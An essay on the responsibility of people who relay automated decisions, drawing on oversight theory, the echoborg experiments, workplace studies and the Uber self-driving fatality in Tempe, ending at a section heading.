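# Who bears responsibility when the human in the loop only relays a machine's decision

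## What it means to relay a machine's decision, and what responsibility requires

Many organisations let software make a decision and keep a person to announce, sign or confirm it. For example, when a flight is overbooked, an airline's booking system may pick the passenger to leave behind, and the gate agent reads the name off a screen and tells the passenger. The agent did not choose that passenger, cannot see why the system did, and cannot reverse the choice. Such a person is a relay, someone who passes on a machine's decision without in practice deciding anything.

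Relays work in banks, hospitals, welfare offices and control rooms. Lawmakers and companies often want a person there because someone who can step in looks like protection against a faulty machine, and can also take questions. The economist Davies is more critical of such arrangements in *The Unaccountability Machine*, where he calls systems that hand decisions to a complex rule book "accountability sinks". When a decision is wrong, the person it harms meets the relay but usually not the deployer, meaning the organisation that put the system to use and set the terms on which people work with it. Whether it is fair to hold the relay responsible depends on how much the relay could have done about the decision, and on what responsibility requires.

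### From mouthpiece to decider

People at the end of an automated process differ in how much they can change the outcome. A mouthpiece, like the gate agent, only announces the decision. A confirmer must approve it, or at least has the chance to stop it. A decider treats the machine's output as advice and makes the decision personally. Real jobs are often hard to place among these roles, and a job title such as "reviewer" helps little.

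Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make the scale precise by treating the person as an oracle. In computability theory, which studies what programs can compute, an oracle is an imaginary black box that a program can consult in the middle of a run and whose answers it takes as given. A question to the person is a "real query" if at least two possible answers would leave the program with different sets of reachable outputs. An emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, does not count towards this test.

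Counting the real queries then sorts the set-ups. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate them with a program that plans a car journey.

| Place on the scale | Real queries to the person | Name in Chiodo and colleagues | The route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmer | None; the person can only stop the process | Trivial monitoring | The program shows one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it |
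| Decider at the end | Exactly one, after which the program halts | Endpoint action | The program shows several routes (fastest, most fuel-efficient and so on), and the driver picks one |
| Decider throughout | More than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance | Involved interaction | The driver wants to visit a sibling; the program asks when, with whom and carrying what, and may end by suggesting the train |

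A mouthpiece falls outside the table because the program takes no input from that person and gives them no way to intervene. In mathematical terms, under trivial monitoring the program computes a fixed function regardless of what the person thinks. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, and involved interaction to a Turing reduction.

A bank clerk whose software recommends refusing a loan is a trivial monitor if she can only sign the refusal or leave it unsigned, because neither choice grants the loan. If she can enter "grant" instead, she has a real query to answer. But this classification describes what she could change, and a clerk who can enter "grant" but signs 400 refusals a day unread is still a relay. Chiodo and colleagues note that a system might also prompt a person for answers it could compute itself, such as the sum of one and one, or collect a genuine judgement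 without using it. They also show that a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to a single choice at the end from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. A driver choosing a route could answer the questions but could never read the whole list, so the formal class alone does not show whether the person has a workable task.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two terms that people often mix up by what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop must act before the machine's decision takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can step in. An older ten-level scale of automation puts the two at neighbouring levels, where the computer acts if the human approves (level five) or unless the human vetoes in time (level six). A distracted person therefore holds up every decision at level five but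 lets every decision through at level six. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those levels.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval in the loop turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of work is high, and monitoring on the loop relies on vigilance that declines over time. Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as human-in-the-loop even when it has become routine, but add that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging anything is not overseeing anything. This closely describes the confirming relay, who must sign before the process can finish but faces no real query, because the signature cannot change the result.

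### What a person needs in order to check a machine

Even a person with a real question to answer may be unable to answer it well. Checking a machine takes information, time, skill and authority, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. The loan clerk needs information about the applicant from somewhere other than the software's score, because she cannot tell from the score alone whether it is wrong. She needs enough time to read each file. She needs to know what a sound application looks like, ideally from having judged some herself. She also needs a recognised right to disagree, which requires a manager who does not hold each disagreement against her.

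Authority is easy to overlook, since a person can hold the title without the power. At Wimbledon in July 2025, where an electronic system had replaced the line judges, a ball landed clearly long on Centre Court, but no call came because the system was off. The tournament had also scrapped its replay reviews, the Associated Press (2025) reported, and the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who would have won the game on a correct call, said afterwards that the umpire had also seen the ball out and could have taken the initiative. "That's why he's there," she told reporters, in remarks published by the WTA, the women's tour. It is less clear whether he had the authority to do so. The Tennis.com article *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* found no rule on overruling the technology in that year's Grand Slam rulebook and called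 the extent of umpires' authority unclear.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a related list. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise it, an effective overseer has an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The last two concern the person's will, which the conditions above leave out. A clerk with every resource she needs may still approve files without checking them properly because she is tired, or because her bonus depends on how many she closes.

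Working alongside a machine also changes people. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", on which Baum and Laux draw, that the work left to the human is often more demanding than before, and that the human has had less practice at it.

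### When review adds errors

A weak check can be worse than none. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer goes through all 10,000, catches 10% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the 9,800 correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 20 errors but introduces 49. That leaves 229 wrong decisions, 29 more than if the reviewer had relayed every decision unchanged.

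In general, let N be the number of decisions, e the machine's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

wrong decisions after review = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

Review lowers the number of wrong decisions only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which is the same as requiring

c / f > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 49, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Someone who wrongly overturns 0.5% of correct decisions would have to catch more than 24.5% of the errors for the review to do any good. The required ratio rises as machines improve. If the machine errs in 50 cases out of 10,000, the ratio is 199, and the same reviewer would have to catch more than 99.5% of the errors.

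The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan. If letting a machine's error stand does harm A and spoiling a correct decision does harm B, review prevents more harm than it causes when Aec is greater than B(1 − e)f. In the example, this happens when A is more than 2.45 times B, not counting the reviewer's wages. Review can therefore be worthwhile, but we can't assume that adding a person will only help. The rates are invented for illustration, but Chiodo and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova (2024) suggesting that a human in the loop can increase the uptake of automated decisions while reducing their accuracy.

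### Causing, being to blame, answering and paying

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a harm, and people tend to confuse them when they argue about relays. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, a clerk signs the letter, and the applicant loses a house. The clerk is one cause of the harm, since the letter would not have gone out without her signature. Whether she is also to blame depends on whether she was at fault and whether resentment towards her would be fitting. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify the decision to the applicant. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm or be punished for it, and the law may place it on the bank even if no individual did anything wrong. Courts also have their own tests of how much human involvement a decision must contain.

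In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that a person who owes an answer may offer a justification, which denies that anyone did wrong, or an excuse, which admits the wrong but shows that blaming this person for it would be unfair. The person remains open to blame only if both fail. They also argue that a person can be answerable without being at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had the opportunity to respond to at the time, and nobody can respond to a harm they could not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm.

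Their account concerns people who set AI agents to work, but it also applies to people who relay a machine's decision. The bank chose the software, the staffing and the number of minutes per file, so it had ample opportunity to take precautions, while the clerk may have had none. On this view, the applicant should demand reasons from the bank. The clerk can say only that the system refused the loan, which tells the applicant where the decision came from but not why it was made.

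### The responsibility gap

Most philosophers who write about blame accept some version of two conditions, control and knowledge. Matthias (2004) combines them in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding the action, can freely form a decision, and can choose from a suitable set of alternatives. His example is a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

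Matthias then changes the case so that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the terrain it crosses. When it falls into a hole, the operator has given no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the decision that led to the fall depended on what the machine had learned on Mars. Nobody had enough control over the machine's behavior to take responsibility for it. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which no person meets the usual conditions for blame for the harm.

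An obvious remedy is to have a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, arguing that if every machine could have an expert in control of it, nobody would need the machine. That is too quick as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, and a deployer may want a machine for its speed even where experts are plentiful. But the objection has some force. The savings that make a machine attractive come largely from not paying for a full second judgement, and a deployer who keeps those savings and has someone sign off on the output has probably hired a person who only relays the machine's decision. Matthias also lists cases in which supervision fails outright, because the machine has information that its operator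 lacks or works too fast for anyone to follow.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the use of AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Baum and colleagues add that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so a user and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Some of the disagreement fades when the different senses of responsibility are separated. Matthias's argument for a gap is strongest for blame, and much weaker as a case that no one owes the victim an explanation or compensation.

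### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually blame someone even when there is a responsibility gap, and often it is the human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system. Elish also calls operators in this position "liability sponges."

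Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing that too much water was flowing, they shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers of the control room, received less attention. (Elish's other main case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.)

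Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that their share of the blame did not match the control they had. They were not relays, since they overrode an automatic safety system on their own judgement. If people who made their own decisions can be blamed this way, someone who only relays decisions has even more reason to worry. Elish's evidence is a close reading of famous accidents and their press coverage, which shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

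A system's design can make the pattern more likely. Chiodo and colleagues observe that a person's contribution is easy to identify under trivial monitoring or endpoint action, because it consists of one or two visible acts. Under involved interaction, human and machine contributions become entangled, and tracing a failure to any one contribution is much harder. The people with the least influence over a decision may therefore be the ones whose part in it is easiest to document.

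### Accepting the role

One objection is that people who relay a machine's decisions took the job voluntarily and know what it means to sign their names. Even Matthias says that an operator who puts an ordinary machine into service according to the manufacturer's specification signals that they accept responsibility for the consequences.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, develop the thought most fully. When military robots choose their own ends, nobody seems to be to blame for what they do. Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do, even if the agreement is that person's only causal link to their acts. Ship's captains accept something similar when they take the post, so others may blame them for their officers'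 wrongdoing without tracing a causal chain. Champagne and Tonkens also expect a commander who faces punishment to be careful about deploying the robots, and they argue that the robots should stay in storage if no one agrees to take the blame.

The argument is strong for people who resemble the captain but weaker for those further down the hierarchy, because it requires consent that is informed and unforced. On the same account, if someone coerces the signer, responsibility arguably passes to the coercer. The commander in the argument receives prestige in exchange and can refuse to deploy the machines. A clerk who must sign to keep a job, and who has never learned the software's error rate, does not clearly meet either condition.

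Even without coercion, accepting a role commits a person to performing it only if the role can be performed. A captain cannot watch every officer, but it is reasonable to hold the captain to the commitment because he or she can train officers, discipline them and relieve them of duty. Somebody who agrees to review 400 files an hour has nine seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer cannot do the job, however willing, and whoever designed it knew or should have known that. The reviewer may still have taken on some liability, depending on the contract and the law. It is harder to take on blame for the machine's error by agreement, because blame requires a fault and agreeing to be blamed does not create one.

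But the reply does not excuse every relay. A clerk who could have read the files and chose not to is at fault in the ordinary way. A clerk who knew the check was impossible but kept certifying that she had done it is also at fault, though less so. She did not make the machine's mistake, but she signed false certificates that other people may have relied on.

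## People who speak a computer's words: the echoborg experiments

The gate agent who reads a name off a screen is the simplest kind of relay because she adds only a voice and a face to the decision. Psychologists have recreated her position in the laboratory by having one person repeat, word for word, what a hidden source says. Their experiments test how often listeners notice and who they think the author is.

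### Milgram's cyranoids

Stanley Milgram, best known for his 1960s experiments on whether people would obey orders to give a stranger electric shocks, began this work at the City University of New York in November 1977. One person, the source, sat in another room and spoke into a microphone. A second person, the shadower, heard the words through an earpiece and immediately repeated them to someone sitting opposite. Milgram called such a pair a "cyranoid", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet gives a handsome but inarticulate nobleman the words to woo Roxane.

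Psychologists call the technique speech shadowing. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, explains that people can repeat speech in their native language with a delay of only a few hundred milliseconds. Since they don't have to think about what to say, they can concentrate on gestures and expressions that fit the words.

In one pilot study, panels of up to six high school teachers judged the intelligence of acting-school students aged 11 and 12 by interviewing them. Each panel met one child who spoke for himself and one who repeated words supplied by Milgram. Milgram then told the teachers that something about the interviews had been very unusual and asked what it was. By his account, no teacher came close to the answer. One had noticed an earpiece and thought the child might have a hearing disability.

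The teachers' questions helped to hide the trick because they were the kind one would ask a child, and so the teachers heard little that a clever child could not have said. Milgram had hoped they would bring up Freud or Wittgenstein, but some stuck to fractions and parts of speech. In social studies, one boy was rated at ninth-grade level when he spoke for himself, and only at tenth-grade level when a professor of psychology supplied his answers.

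In a 1983 letter, Milgram linked cyranoids to his earlier obedience experiments because one person tells another what to do in the experiments and what to say in a cyranoid. The US National Science Foundation twice refused to fund the cyranoid research, and he died in 1984 without publishing it.

In *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) describe two replications that strengthen the evidence for the finding. In the simpler one, which the British Psychological Society also reported, 40 people each spent ten minutes getting to know a 26-year-old man. For half of them he spoke freely, and for the other half he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman in the next room. Nobody in either group believed he was repeating someone else's words. In the other replication, a 12-year-old boy and a university professor took turns as source and shadower in 20-minute interviews.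 The vast majority of the interviewers thought the person in front of them was giving his own answers.

### A chatbot in place of the hidden speaker

In *A truly human interface* (2015), the same two psychologists replaced the human source with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". Speech recognition was then too slow and inaccurate, so in most of the experiments a researcher typed the participant's words into the chatbot. The researcher listened from another room through a hidden microphone, typed as fast as possible and paraphrased the longer turns. When a reply appeared, the researcher read it aloud into a microphone, and the shadower heard it in her ear and repeated it to the participant. In four randomly chosen conversations, the reply began on average 5.15 seconds after the participant stopped talking.

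Two people therefore stood between the machine and the listener, and neither had any say in the content. The researchers did supply a few answers, because the chatbot, Cleverbot, builds its replies from past conversations with strangers and has no stable identity. Whenever a participant asked for a name, an occupation or a home town, the answer was Kim, psychology student or London.

Newsreaders and politicians also speak words that other people wrote, but Gillespie and Corti (2016) write in *The Body That Speaks* that a teleprompter or a prepared speech cannot adapt to a two-way conversation. An echoborg replies to whatever the listener has just said, which listeners usually take as a sign that the speaker is thinking.

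### Three experiments

Corti and Gillespie first ran a version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator converses with a machine and a person and must say which is which. The interrogators typed whatever they liked to Cleverbot and to a human stranger for ten minutes. Twenty-one of them read the replies as text, and the other 20 heard them spoken by two women sitting opposite. All 21 who read text identified the real human, as did 18 of the 20 who faced the women, a difference small enough to be chance. But Cleverbot's average rating for human-likeness was 4.05 out of 10 when a woman spoke its words, compared with 2.14 in text, even though the interrogators knew she would say nothing of her own. The stranger's rating was no higher in speech (8.15) than in text (8.76).

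In an experiment about authorship, the researcher told another 58 people that they would talk either to someone passing on a chatbot's words or to someone pretending to be a chatbot and making the words up. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was inventing them, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat across from a human speaker.

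The last experiment came closest to ordinary life. The researcher told 41 people only that they would chat with another participant, and three chatbots supplied the replies. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who had read the replies as text said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who had heard a woman speak them face to face.

However, 15 of those 20 suspected that the woman was acting or giving scripted answers. They rated her no more human-like than the others rated the text, and they felt less comfortable, at 3.44 out of 10 against 5.52. Corti and Gillespie found that people who had read the chatbot's replies most often used words such as "computer" and "robotic". People who had heard the replies from the woman attributed the software's failings to her, calling her "awkward", "shy" and "introverted", and three called her "autistic".

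### How far the results reach

The samples were small, so if 3 people in 20 sense a machine, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, although even the top of that range is well below the 67% found with text. One woman did all the speaking in the authorship experiment and another did all of it in the everyday one, so their manner may have affected the results. People in a psychology laboratory also expect tricks, and Corti and Gillespie think somebody who met an echoborg at a party might be less inclined to suspect an act.

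The chatbots of 2015 were also poor at conversation. Corti and Gillespie describe a baffled participant who said "Sorry?" and got the reply "I forgive you." Current chatbots rarely make mistakes this bad, which probably makes a human relay harder to detect. Their fluency may also narrow the gap between the two conditions, since a fluent chatbot could pass for a person in text as well. The Turing test results also suggest this, because the human stranger's words gained nothing from being spoken by a person.

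A more basic limit is that the experiments measured who participants thought had come up with the words. Nobody was harmed, and no participant had to say who was at fault. Believing that someone came up with a remark is plausibly a step towards blaming them for it, but that needs separate evidence, such as the finding in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) that people shift responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team.

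### Borrowed words in court

In January 2023 Joshua Browder, chief executive of the New York company DoNotPay, announced what amounted to an echoborg for traffic court. A defendant in California would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing, and a small speaker would dictate replies from ChatGPT and other text generators into the defendant's ear, according to NPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023). The defendant was to repeat them verbatim. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that DoNotPay had reportedly agreed to cover any fines.

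The device was never used at the hearing, which was due on 22 February. Browder told NPR that several state bar associations, which license and regulate lawyers, had threatened the company, and that one official had pointed out that practising law without a licence can bring six months in jail. The threats he described concerned the business that would have supplied the words, not the defendant who would have spoken them. On that view, a person who repeats legal arguments from an earpiece is a client, and the party at the other end is practising law. DoNotPay's offer to pay fines fits this view only partly, because the company would have paid the fine for a loss but the judgment would still have gone against the defendant.

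A defendant probably could not have checked the arguments before saying them. They would have had only a few seconds for each, and people who know enough law to spot a bad argument have less need of the device. If the US Federal Trade Commission is right, the company had not checked in advance either. The FTC's complaint, which concerned advertising and not the courtroom plan, charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at a human lawyer's level. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000 and forbids it to advertise such performance without evidence (FTC, 2025).

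Laimonas Jakstys relayed another person's words, not a computer's, while giving evidence in the High Court in England in a dispute over who owned a property company, Oneta. Opposing counsel grew suspicious of his long pauses before answering, according to Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026). His smart glasses were connected to his phone, and after he took them off and disconnected them, a voice came out of the phone. The Law Gazette reported that call logs showed repeated calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", one of them three minutes before he was due in the witness box. Jakstys said the contact was a taxi driver.

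Jakstys also suggested that ChatGPT might have produced the voice, but the judge rejected that explanation, according to PetaPixel's *Judge Rejects Evidence Because Man Was Wearing Smart Glasses in Court* (2026). The judge found him untruthful and threw out all his evidence (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Jakstys rightly bore the consequences, because he willingly took part in the arrangement and lied about it. His pauses also gave him away, whereas the participants who waited about five seconds for each of an echoborg's replies mostly attributed the strangeness to acting. Counsel cross-examining a witness has much more reason to be suspicious than a volunteer in a chat.

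### A candidate who promised not to decide

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 on a promise to relay the decisions of VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology, and to serve as its "meat avatar". StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor* reported that he would have attended ribbon-cuttings and signed the paperwork that made VIC's policies official. OpenAI cut off his access in June, saying its terms did not allow political campaigning, but Miller rebuilt the bot on the same service. He came fourth, with 327 of the 11,036 votes (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*).

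The authorities refused to treat the bot, VIC, as a candidate. Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) explained that Wyoming law allows only qualified electors to stand and that VIC was not a registered voter, so the ballot carried Miller's own name. If Miller had won, he would have held the mayor's powers. His promise to voters would not have removed his power to refuse to sign any policy he thought harmful.

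Miller's position was nearly the reverse of the bank clerk's. The clerk must face the applicant but has no authority to change the result, whereas Miller would have had the authority and declined to use it. Each time he signed one of VIC's policies unread, he would have been making that decision again. After the election Miller announced an organisation to promote the same model, with humans as the "legal and physical intermediaries" that current systems require. But the law requires a human mayor partly so that a person makes the choices and answers for them, and a mayor who acts only as an intermediary signs policies without judging them.

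### Prompts that nobody else can hear

Relaying a machine's words now takes much simpler equipment than it did when a researcher typed in the next room. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers to its wearer through earbuds, so other people cannot hear it. It is meant to speak only occasionally, one to three words at a time, for instance to supply a forgotten word or correct a fact. A wearer who hears a name and builds a sentence around it is still the author of that sentence. If the same earbuds delivered whole answers and the wearer repeated them, the wearer would be a shadower in Milgram's sense. Most users will probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and a listener cannot tell where.

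Some of the burden falls on the other people in the room. The system in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) listens continuously and keeps a lasting profile of its wearer, including names and relationships that come up in conversation. Its developers acknowledge that bystanders have not consented to the monitoring and cannot see the profile. They say anyone deploying the system would need rules on consent and disclosure, but they do not address what those rules should be.

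Wearers are unlikely to volunteer the information. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) examined how workers justify hiding AI's part in what they say and write at work. The researchers coded the concealment as clear in 29% of the cases that involved a worker's voice, but in only 11% of those in which AI covered for a worker's uncertainty. Workers could see that passing off a machine's style as their own called for an excuse. When a chatbot helped them look surer than they were, they mostly described it as efficiency and seemed not to notice that they were hiding anything. Hidden uncertainty is more serious than a borrowed style for a listener who has to decide how far to trust an answer.

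### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Most people who speak for a machine at work do so openly, without an earpiece. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had worked with a decision system for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

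Automated underwriting software approved or denied each loan, and the five finance workers relayed the result to the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," a banker said. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", the person from whom those affected can demand an account of the institution's decision. The workers often had no account to give. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and denied the other, and all he could offer was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry."

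Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical costs or natural disasters. In their experience, these applicants were better risks than the software rated them, but it gave the managers few ways to record the circumstances or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has shifted to the machine.

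The healthcare workers, all physicians, had software that flagged possible findings, but they made the final call as part of normal practice. The division between the system's role and the human's was less clear in management. A recruiting director could in principle depart from the system's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Staff at a restaurant chain followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection, then went back to arranging the work as they preferred. People with formal discretion may therefore relay a machine's decisions more often than people without it, depending on the consequences they face for disagreeing.

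Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are. Each arrangement came almost entirely from one line of work, so the difference between bankers and physicians may partly reflect their professions. Lee and colleagues also spoke only to workers, who might understate their own discretion. A larger field study had similar findings. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years and found that employers expected them to justify and defend AI decisions they had not made. When workers no longer learned anything from the people they gave explanations to, having to explain often pressured them to go along with the machine.

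### What the listener is owed

How much a listener should know about the source of the words depends on what the words are for. A court asks a witness what he remembers, so words from anyone else defeat the purpose even if they are true. Jakstys gave his evidence through an interpreter, and the court allowed it because everyone knew that the interpreter was speaking and whose answers they were supposed to be. A job interviewer also wants to know what the candidate knows, so a candidate who repeats a chatbot's answers deceives her. But someone who rings a bank's call centre wants the bank's answer, and he may not care whether the agent composed it, provided that it is correct and the bank takes responsibility for it.

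A refused loan applicant needs to know more than where the decision came from. When Lee and colleagues had finance workers design better explanations, the workers designed them for the customer and included the changes to the application that would have led to a different result. That would help an applicant decide what to do next, but it would help less for the applicant who went bankrupt after a hurricane, who needs someone with the power to reconsider.

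Rules written for chatbots will miss many of these cases. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that an AI system should always identify itself when a user asks whether it is human. If a person is speaking the system's words, that person can truthfully answer yes. The listener would have to ask who wrote the words, which Milgram's teachers never thought to do. The duty to disclose therefore has to fall on the speaker or, if the speaker is an employee, on the deployer that set up the arrangement and decides what staff may say about it.

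### Whether telling people shifts responsibility

Disclosure works only if people believe it. In one of Milgram's demonstration videos, he tells a participant that the woman opposite is only repeating someone else's words, and the participant refuses to believe it until she shows the radio receiver. Some evidence suggests that disclosure can correct a listener's judgement. Andrea Martin, one of Milgram's students, showed viewers a video of a person giving typically liberal or conservative answers, and told some of them that the person was only repeating a source. Martin predicted that these viewers would still attribute the opinions to the speaker, but Corti reports that the results did not support this. The study was an unpublished master's thesis and used recorded video, so it is weak evidence about face-to-face conversation.

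Disclosure tells a listener only where the words came from, even if the listener believes it. Concealing a machine's part in what one says is a separate wrong, which openness removes, but openness does not change how much control the speaker had. Miller was completely open and would still have been responsible for every policy he signed, because he could have refused. The banker's customers may know that software denied the loan, but their knowing does not make her any more able to reverse it.

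People who say openly that they are only relaying a decision can redirect demands for reasons, if they can point to someone able to answer. An interpreter can refer questions to the speaker. Telling an applicant that "the computer decided" doesn't identify anyone to ask, so a bank that wants to spare its staff the questions has to give the applicant the name of a person who can explain the decision and change it.

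## The safety driver in Uber's test car, Tempe 2018

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car to take over when the software fails. The driver is a human on the loop, meaning the car's decisions take effect unless the driver intervenes. Rafaela Vasquez was doing this job for Uber on 18 March 2018, when her test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

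Unlike the bank clerk who can only sign a refusal, Vasquez could override the machine at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. Her prosecutors said she had one task and neglected it. Her defenders reply that Uber gave her a task that people do badly, then removed most of the safeguards that would have protected Herzberg when Vasquez failed.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent further ones and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was night, but the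 street lights were on. Herzberg, the pedestrian, was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
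| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
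| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round her; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its type. It usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, each either stationary or about to travel parallel to the car.

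Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could infer this only from their movement, and only if the label stayed the same for long enough. Uber's trainers, however, used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

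### The brakes that did not come on

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

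After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had braked hard when the pause began, it might still have hit Herzberg, but at far less than 39 mph. It was then about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet, plus the distance it travelled before the brakes reached full force.

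The Volvo XC90 came with a system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had this system switch off whenever its own software was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

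Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing on public roads that December.

### Where Vasquez was looking

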